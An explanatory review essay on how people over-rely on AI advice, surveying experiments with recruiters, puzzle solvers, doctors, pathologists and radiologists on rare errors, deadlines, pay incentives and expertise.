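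The results from the unaided group also don't fully fit the title's image of people falling asleep. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. The clearest effect was that the weaker AI made people work harder than usual, perhaps because they were weighing its advice against their own view. Recruiters with the better AI also did not get worse with repetition. Their lead over the unaided group was 1.9 percentage points in the first half of the 32 applications and 2.5 in the second.

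Collins's more basic objection is that the 85% AI would have done better without the recruiters. Recruiters using it made about 26 mistakes per 100 decisions, while the AI alone would have made 15, so at least 10 of the 26 must have come from rejecting correct advice. Recruiters also wrongly rejected about 15% of the perfect AI's advice. Dell'Acqua's model excludes this kind of loss because it assumes that effort always reveals the truth, but in the experiment, recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time.

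Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The descriptions of the two imperfect AIs differed in wording as well as in numbers. The better one had made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes", so it is unclear which difference the recruiters were reacting to. He is more optimistic about the time and effort results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people spend more time when they expect poor advice, but weak evidence that a firm would get better decisions by buying a worse AI.

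### When the help is withdrawn

People who leave more of their work to an AI could become less able to do it themselves, and so less able to notice when the AI has done it badly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested a short-term version of this with 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems in two experiments and answered reading questions in a third. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. A control group worked without AI throughout. The table compares the two groups on those three problems.

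| | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could pass that test by using the AI, so more of them stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test before anyone had AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

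The help had lasted only about ten minutes, and people are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in that time. In each experiment, the number of skipped problems rose by about half as much as the number of solved problems fell. Some of the people who skipped would have failed anyway, but this suggests that much of the drop came from reluctance to try rather than lost skill. If the same is true of Spatola's chatbot users, they may have missed obvious errors because they had stopped looking for them.

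People's performance seemed to depend on how they used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. This resembles Spatola's contrast between answers and instructions, except that here people chose how to use the AI. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but its three easy problems were a poor measure of motivation, and the people who asked for answers may be the ones who would have given up anyway.

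None of this directly measures how well people check an AI's answers. The researchers had given the AI the solutions to the fraction problems, so participants had no practice at catching its mistakes, and nobody asked them to judge a wrong answer afterwards. Someone unwilling to work through a problem alone might still recognise a bad solution when shown one. Payment also didn't depend on correct answers, which made skipping problems more attractive than it would be for a professional.

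### Why people miss rare errors

A reviewer who keeps both skill and motivation may still miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later demonstrations with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards.

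People don't generally become worse at telling targets from other things. For *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no consistent effect on people's sensitivity, meaning their ability to distinguish a target from a non-target. It did make them much readier to answer that nothing was there. Signal detection theory, the usual model of such tasks, expresses the difference with two numbers, sensitivity (d′) and the person's leaning towards "nothing there" (c):

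share of targets missed = Φ(c − d′/2)

share of false alarms = Φ(−c − d′/2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a d′ of 2.95 and no bias toward either answer (c = 0), a person misses 7% of targets and raises false alarms on 7% of the other images. If c rises to 0.95, the same person misses 30% of targets and raises false alarms on less than 1% of the other images.

Some leaning of this kind is sensible. Under the same model, when targets appear in 1% of images, someone who cared only about the number of right answers would miss about half of them, because the false alarms avoided would outnumber the targets missed. But a missed cancer or weapon usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

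Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. They tracked mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, asking reviewers to be more suspicious may help less than giving them shorter or more varied sessions.

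It is uncertain how far the effect applies to checking AI advice. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every trial whether they were right, because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Many reviewers seldom find out whether they were right, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect at work. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias.

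Rarity has the opposite effect in some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback. As examples of a category become rarer, people start to include doubtful cases. A reviewer looking for misleading paragraphs might therefore start to reject good ones as the drafts improve.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024) reports a closer test, in which people searched images for target letters while a mock AI drew boxes around supposed targets. As the AI became more accurate, people got faster and made fewer mistakes overall. But they also became more likely to accept a box drawn around the wrong letter, apparently because they no longer looked carefully at what was inside. When the AI was poor, people who recognised this were much better at finding the targets it missed than people who overestimated it.

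### Fewer errors to miss

The obvious reply is that a better AI leaves fewer errors to miss. What matters for the final decisions is the product of two numbers:

escaped errors per draft = error rate × share of errors missed

By this measure, the low-prevalence effect in Wolfe's experiment is much less alarming. People missed 3.5 targets per 100 images when half the images contained targets, and 0.3 per 100 when 1% did. The number of missed targets fell by more than 90%, even though the share of targets missed quadrupled.

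More errors will escape review only if the share the reviewer misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Suppose 1% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer misses 30% of those errors. If the error rate halves, more errors will escape only if the reviewer misses over 60% of them. If the rate falls below 0.3%, fewer will escape even if the reviewer misses every one. So as the AI improves, the number of escaped errors will eventually fall, though it may rise for a while first.

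Results from a mobile game about airport scanning suggest that such a stretch is possible. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At those detection rates, players would miss 0.8 items per 1,000 bags if the items appeared exactly 1% of the time, and 1.1 if they appeared exactly 0.15% of the time. That is the least favourable comparison, since many of the rarest items would have appeared less than 0.15% of the time. It also compares different items, some of which may have been harder to see.

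The reply is weaker when some mistakes are more serious than others. Suppose an insurer's AI makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 claims, 950 minor and 50 serious. A new version makes only 50 minor mistakes but still makes 50 serious ones. If the share of mistakes that reviewers miss rises from 10% to 30%, the total missed falls from 100 to 30, but the number of serious mistakes missed rises from 5 to 15. An audit that only counted mistakes would show a large improvement. Reviewers could avoid much of the increase in missed serious mistakes if they knew where to expect them. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative reports a related conclusion from Bastani and Cachon's research, that an AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses is easier to oversee than one that is uniformly reliable.

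Reviews also achieve less when errors are rare. A reviewer who misses 30% of errors catches 7 per 1,000 drafts when the error rate is 1%, and 0.7 when it is 0.1%. Under Lijo's rule, the reviewer would often stop checking in this situation. If a firm keeps the review anyway, it shouldn't assume that people will catch as large a share of errors as they did in a trial where a third of the advice was wrong.

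Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* describes an experiment in which individuals missed more than half of the rare items, which were images of cancerous cells. Combining seven judgements by majority vote increased the share missed, because most people had missed the typical target and outvoted the few who saw it. Voting did reduce misses when cancerous cells were more common. Letting any single reviewer's objection trigger a second look would avoid the problem but produce more false alarms.

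Slowing people down has a poor record too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to help people find rare targets, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they hadn't looked at. In the paper's first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback, either all with planted targets or some with and some without, raised the share of real targets the students found without a noticeable increase in false alarms. Airport security already uses a similar system that projects images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

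The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common rather than from the feedback. When students had to look for both T's and O's, planting one letter more often mainly helped them find that letter. An employer who plants mistakes in AI drafts would therefore need to copy the kinds of mistakes the current AI makes, and update them when the AI changes.

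## How deadlines and rewards change the use of AI advice

Reviewers need time to find errors even when they know what kinds to look for, and many work to a quota. Deadlines make people less accurate even without AI, so extra mistakes under pressure don't prove that people are accepting more bad advice. To find out whether they are, researchers need to record what people do with wrong advice and compare their results with those of people who face the same deadline without AI.

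### Why a deadline might increase reliance

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a simple reason to expect more overreliance under pressure. In their model, a person who sees AI advice can accept it or work out an answer alone. A correct decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one brings a penalty β, and working alone takes effort λ, measured in the same units. Someone who wants the best return accepts the advice when

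chance that the AI is right ≥ chance that the person is right − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose an assessor working alone would get 85% of claims right and the AI gets 75% right. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and working through a claim takes effort equivalent to losing 0.3 points. The assessor should then accept the AI's advice if its chance of being right is at least 85% − 15%, or 70%. Since the AI is right 75% of the time, the assessor takes its answer, even though working alone would produce more correct answers. If the reward and penalty both double, the threshold rises to 77.5%, which the AI doesn't meet, so doing the work becomes worthwhile.

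A deadline increases λ, because time spent on one claim is no longer available for the next. It probably also makes the person less accurate. Both changes favour accepting the advice, whether it is right or wrong, while a bonus for accuracy has the opposite effect. The model assumes that accepting advice takes no time, which isn't always true.

### Puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked online participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of logical rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1 point, a second medicine that matched fewer symptoms scored half a point, and the others scored nothing. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a one-line reason. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the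 second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could then revise, which is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles without advice, and a fourth never had AI. To create pressure, the researchers displayed a countdown for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle. The puzzle timer turned red at zero and kept counting into negative numbers, but participants could still answer.

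In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the advice came first, overreliance (the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people adopted) was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). But people who had worked with timers kept up the faster pace after the timers were gone, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave each of the 316 people in the second experiment a single 20-minute block, either with or without timers.

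| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds, no timer | Seconds, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | | |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

When the AI's advice came first, time pressure raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008) but lowered the average score by only 0.03 points, compared with 0.15 for people without AI. Only 40% of the recommendations were wrong or second-best, so people adopted about seven more bad recommendations per 100 puzzles, and some of those still earned half a point. So on average, people in a hurry gained a lot from the advice, and they were fastest when it came first. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that this format offered the best trade-off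 between accuracy and time under pressure.

The 18 points may overstate the increase in blind acceptance. A participant short of time can reasonably confirm that a second-best medicine is acceptable and move on. People in a hurry would presumably also settle for second-best more often without AI, and the measure doesn't subtract those cases. Some people were also more prone to overreliance than others, and those who adopted more bad recommendations than most in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the second ten, with or without timers.

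### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people decide whether to ask for advice. Their three experiments used seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A GPT-4o chatbot was available beside each problem. It had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short explanation.

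The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others could consult one and did so on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with it solved 71.0% of the problems for which it had the right answer and 31.5% of those for which it had the wrong one. Their average confidence rating was 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without the chatbot. Confidence was not reliably lower among people whose chatbot had been wrong more often.

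Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They measured whether people adopted the answer but not how closely they scrutinized it, so some people may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing. The chatbot's mistakes were also unusually hard to resist, because each was the answer a person was likely to think of anyway.

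### How accurate the AI has to be

These results make it possible to work out how often the AI must be right for people to do as well with it as without it. The earlier formula, accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r, still applies if a is the accuracy of people's final answers when the advice is right and r is their accuracy when it is wrong. If u is their unaided accuracy, the break-even value of p is

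break-even AI accuracy = (u − r)/(a − r) = (45.8 − 31.5)/(71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 36%

So a chatbot that was wrong almost two times in three would have left these people no worse off on average. This break-even accuracy is low because people working alone got most of the problems wrong. Right advice raised their accuracy by 25.2 points, while wrong advice lowered it by only 14.3. People who are good at a task need a more accurate AI to break even. For the quick insurance reviewer described earlier, the break-even accuracy is about 81%.

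A tool can pass this test comfortably and still do harm. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, and its users' average works out at 51.3% correct answers, 5.5 points above the unaided baseline. If it had been right 90% of the time, the average would have been about 67%. Wrong advice would have been rarer, but people would still have got only 31.5% of the problems with wrong advice right, compared with 45.8% if they had worked alone.

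This matters for accountability because the gains and losses fall on different cases. A patient whose doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis does not benefit from other patients' better diagnoses, and the doctor has to answer for that decision. The break-even accuracy also rises, from 36% to 63%, if a mistake on a case with wrong advice does three times as much damage as a mistake on any other case.

The calculation also assumes that the AI's mistakes fall on cases of average difficulty. Shaw and Nave ensured this by choosing at random where the chatbot would be wrong. A real AI may instead fail on cases that people find easy, as GPT-4 did on the brand-strategy task that most consultants solved without it, and people then lose more by following it. The values of a and r might also change with a different AI, since recruiters put in more effort when they expected weaker advice.

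### Thirty seconds per problem

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 of 485 people 30 seconds for each problem and counted late answers as wrong. Everyone had access to the chatbot on all but one randomly placed problem, which provided the unaided baseline.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
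| Right advice followed, when people asked | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong advice followed, when people asked | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit reduced accuracy by about the same amount with and without the chatbot, and people followed no more wrong advice than before. They followed less of the right advice, which might mean they became worse at telling right advice from wrong, but this drop in selectivity could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Most of the harm therefore looks like a general loss of accuracy.

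Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the advice was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. The break-even accuracy, at which the chatbot would have to perform for these people to match the unaided baseline, fell from about 44% to 35%. The comparison is rough because they had chosen to use the chatbot and may have differed from the rest. But it shows how a deadline can make a tool easier to justify on average, even though its users do worse when its advice is wrong.

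A pooled analysis of all three experiments seems to show the opposite. When people asked for advice and got a wrong answer, the odds that they adopted it rather than rejecting it and solving the problem were about three times as high under time pressure (odds ratio 3.19, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). But adoption rose by only about four points, to 80%. Successful rejections fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%, while cases in which people rejected the advice but still answered wrongly rose by about eight points, to 13.8%. So the deadline mainly hurt people who rejected the chatbot's advice but then couldn't find the right answer in time.

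### Ten seconds per tissue image

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, on a task from their own work. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If it contains too little, the test can wrongly come back negative.

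The researchers used 25% tumour cells, the level needed for one kind of DNA sequencing, as the dividing line. They counted a case as automation bias if the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the line, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the expert then switched to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each. Both totals include every image for which the AI was right, so the experts accepted more than 7% of the AI's wrong advice. Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the AI, because experts' estimates vary a good deal on this task and no group repeated it without AI help.

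Time pressure did seem to make the mistakes bigger. In the cases of automation bias, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread of errors, that difference could easily be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that, across all the images, the experts moved further towards the AI's estimates when there was a countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the estimate) to 1 (adopting it), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it (p = 0.017). If an expert moves further towards every estimate, their error will be larger when the AI is wrong.

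The AI also cut the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But it didn't improve their decisions at the 25% line. When experts changed sides to agree with the AI, they were right 29 times and wrong 38 times.

### Why the results differ

The three research teams tested different tasks and counted different things as overreliance.

| | Alien puzzles, advice first | Reasoning problems | Tissue images |
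|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 60 seconds, not enforced | 30 seconds, late answers wrong | 10 seconds |
| How people got the advice | Already on the screen | By asking a chatbot | Already on the screen |
| What counted as overreliance | Adopting a wrong or second-best recommendation | Adopting a wrong answer | Crossing the 25% line to join the AI |
| Out of | All such recommendations | Wrong answers people asked for | All images |
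| Without the limit | 41% | 74.6% | 7% |
| With the limit | 59% | 72.3% | 7% |

One likely reason is the time it took to get advice. People solving the alien puzzles could save time by accepting an answer already in front of them, while those solving the reasoning problems had to spend part of their 30 seconds asking for one. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, writing a prompt took longer than 30 seconds on average. A tight deadline can therefore discourage people from using a chatbot at all. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people consulted it on 49.9% of problems with a time limit, compared with 53.9% without one. Overreliance also had less room to increase, since people without a limit already followed three-quarters of the wrong advice.

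The pathologists' results depend on how influence is measured. A pathologist can raise an estimate from 10% to 20%, towards an inaccurate AI estimate of 40%, without crossing the 25% threshold. The average change in estimates captures this shift, which a count of threshold crossings would miss.

The timing of the pressure may also matter. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving people less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on how much they relied on the advice, but giving them less time to revise usually reduced their reliance, presumably because keeping their first answer was quickest. In all of these experiments, people may have favoured whichever answer took the least time, but that is an explanation after the fact.

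Good advice also helps more under time pressure. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read seven documents about a polluted water supply and write an essay on whether the town should accept the polluter's offer. The essay score was mainly a count of valid arguments and references to the documents. With ten minutes, people who had a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the time scored 3.80 on average, those who had it throughout scored 3.49, and those without it scored 2.75. With 30 minutes, the pattern tended to reverse, and people who had used the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people without it. The researchers saw no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so the study does not show how wrong advice affects people in a hurry.

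### Paying for right answers

Employers can also reward accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they had asked for, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of all advice.

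| | Control group | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when its advice was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when its advice was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Break-even AI accuracy | 31% | 53% |

Pay and feedback improved people's work whether or not they had the chatbot, so the rewarded group's gain on problems where the chatbot was wrong is less impressive than it first looks. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered the rewarded group's score by 18.7 points and the control group's by 11.7. That difference may be due to chance, because the unaided figures come from one problem per person. The rewarded group also needed a more accurate chatbot to benefit from it. With one that was right about half the time, they solved 63.3% of the problems, about the same as the 64.2% they solved without it.

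The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. People who have just learned that the chatbot misled them have reason to be careful with the next answer, and most reviewers at work don't get that feedback.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested financial incentives without feedback. They asked people six questions about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and offered them AI answers that were almost always wrong. In three of their five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

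In the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question, people with money at stake asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions and answered 16% correctly. Those without money at stake asked for advice on 5.3 questions and answered 11% correctly. People without AI answered 27% or 28% correctly, whether or not money was at stake. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and money still raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%. This suggests that money also made some people more willing to reject advice they had seen.

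But even with money at stake, people who could use the AI rarely admitted that they didn't know, declining to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without AI. Under the payment rule, those with AI lost an average of about 6 cents per question, though they could have lost nothing by declining every time. People without AI lost only about half a cent. Claims assessors can often do something similar to declining by referring a case to a specialist or asking for more documents. If people behave the same way at work, a ready-made answer may discourage assessors from taking these steps.

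Bonuses don't always reduce overreliance. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) paid people to check the accuracy of sentences written by an AI, and offered some of them double pay for an hour in which they got at least 80% right. On the sentences that a fact-checking AI misjudged, the bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61.4% to 67.1%, but it did not make people who saw that AI's reasoning and verdicts rely on them any less. The average participant got about 70% right, so many may have thought they couldn't earn the bonus.

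The sums in these experiments were small, and the participants did not have to justify their answers to anyone. A professional who could lose a licence may behave differently.

### Paying people to work alone

An employer could instead reward people for reaching their own answer. Holstein and colleagues tried this with 180 people who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted that answer or chose one from a list of 16. One group earned 6 pence for every correct picture. A second group earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had chosen the answer from the list. A third group earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had chosen the answer from the list and the AI's confidence was low.

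| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer accepted directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses affected how people answered much more than they affected accuracy. The paper reports the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but they are about a tenth of a standard deviation between groups of 60, which would ordinarily be well within chance. The targeted bonus appeared to help most with pictures that people tend to judge better than the AI does, where accuracy was 57.3% instead of 49.9%. It also slowed people down, so they identified about 15 pictures correctly in five minutes, compared with 16 in the group without a bonus.

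Many people also collected the bonus without working out the answer themselves. With a bonus on every picture, participants opened the list and then picked the AI's answer 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% in the group without a bonus. Some of them had probably reached the same answer independently, but others told the researchers that they did it for the money. An insurer that paid its assessors for independent decisions could have the same problem if they saw the AI's recommendation first, because it couldn't tell from its records whether an assessor had agreed with the AI or copied it.

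## What wrong advice does to trained professionals

Most participants in the experiments on deadlines and pay were members of the public solving puzzles. Rosbach and colleagues instead tested pathologists, and wrong advice led even them to abandon a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments. Professionals might resist wrong advice better than the public because they know the subject, and some have also learned how AI systems fail. Several experiments have tested whether either kind of knowledge protects them.

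### Twenty hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what AI language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

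According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the doctors had to give three possible diagnoses for each case, list the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group a doctor was in. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. For the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

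These averages cover all six cases, although only three had planted errors. If the errors did no harm on the other three, the doctors lost about 28 points on each case with errors. The loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong recommendation, because consulting the AI was optional and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted it.

Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that it didn't remove the problem. The trial also didn't test doctors working without AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) scored 50 American doctors in much the same way. Those without AI had a median score of 74%, which can serve as a rough baseline. So the doctors with flawed advice may have done about as well as they would have alone, with three good recommendations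 making up for three bad ones. But the two groups worked in different health systems, and the cases may have differed in difficulty.

A course may also come too long before the decision to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that tested a nudge during the task, with 72 doctors trained in using AI.

### What experience changes

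The best-known evidence on experience is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

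| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups' accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points. A hospital that looked only at those cases would see little reason to pay for experienced radiologists. But the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced when the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which can lead to needless tests.

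Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. It is unclear how many of these errors the advice caused because, as Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers had no readings without AI for comparison. The gap between the two columns combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists overstates the harm if correct suggestions helped them at all.

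An experiment with radiographers separates the two effects. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. Each participant saw three examinations, chosen at random from 21. They first answered without the AI, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it, and then its diagnosis and confidence. The AI had performed well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations, and the researchers hadn't planted any of the errors.

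| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | +13.0 | +14.7 |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong (points) | −9.6 | −4.3 |
| Break-even AI accuracy | 42% | 23% |

The last row is the accuracy at which the AI's advice breaks even, calculated as the loss from wrong advice divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from right advice. An AI that was right 57% of the time was above break-even for both groups, and both did better with it on average.

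Qualified radiographers seem to have lost less than half as much accuracy as students when the AI was wrong. However, they made only 39 final judgements on those examinations, and the two groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly. The evidence that students were easier to sway is somewhat stronger, since they reported changing their minds after 32.7% of the AI's diagnoses, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. The setting was also far from clinical, with more than 40% of participants viewing the X-rays on a mobile phone. This may help explain why participants were right only about half the time before seeing any advice.

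In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe their study of intensive care, in which most participants were also students. The 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten historical cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both. Participants did well if they gave higher ratings to patients who turned out to be emergencies than to the others.

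Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI's most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. A fall of more than 100% is possible because the score measures a difference. If a nurse working alone rates emergencies four points higher than other patients, doing 100% worse would mean rating them the same, and doing 120% worse would mean rating emergencies 0.8 points lower.

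These figures describe the extremes of the AI's performance, so they are a poor guide to an average shift. But they show how much worse people can perform when an AI fails on cases they find easy, as it did here. The researchers also concluded that participants couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and hadn't simply stopped trying. If so, giving nurses more time to check predictions would achieve little unless they also had better evidence to check them against.

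### Missed cancers and false alarms

Professionals may resist some kinds of wrong advice better than others. The detection rate of the ten British breast-screening readers fell from 71% to 39% on cancers the AI had missed. But AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, on cases where the AI had marked something harmless, the same readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI, compared with 21% without it six weeks earlier.

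One possible explanation is that readers suspected cancer only in the places the AI had marked. They would then miss cancers elsewhere but also raise fewer false alarms there. The AI also gave each mark a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with AI, even though it had placed three marks. The highest score among those marks was 35 out of 100.

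Eye-tracking cameras recorded a slight drop in attention. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 unaided, and each fixation was 0.02 seconds shorter. Those changes are small compared with the drop in the detection rate, which nearly halved. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. If so, making them look for longer would not be enough.

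The time savings also raise a concern, because readers were quickest on images where the AI had marked nothing. They took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. If the AI misses a cancer on an unmarked image, catching it depends entirely on the reader.

### Errors people would have made anyway

A professional who gives the same wrong answer as the AI might have given it anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens.

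Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by an AI. In 140 of the 260 consultations, a separate AI assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background but showed the doctor nothing. The doctors could not look anything up in either condition. The assistant made its own mistakes, and its main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations.

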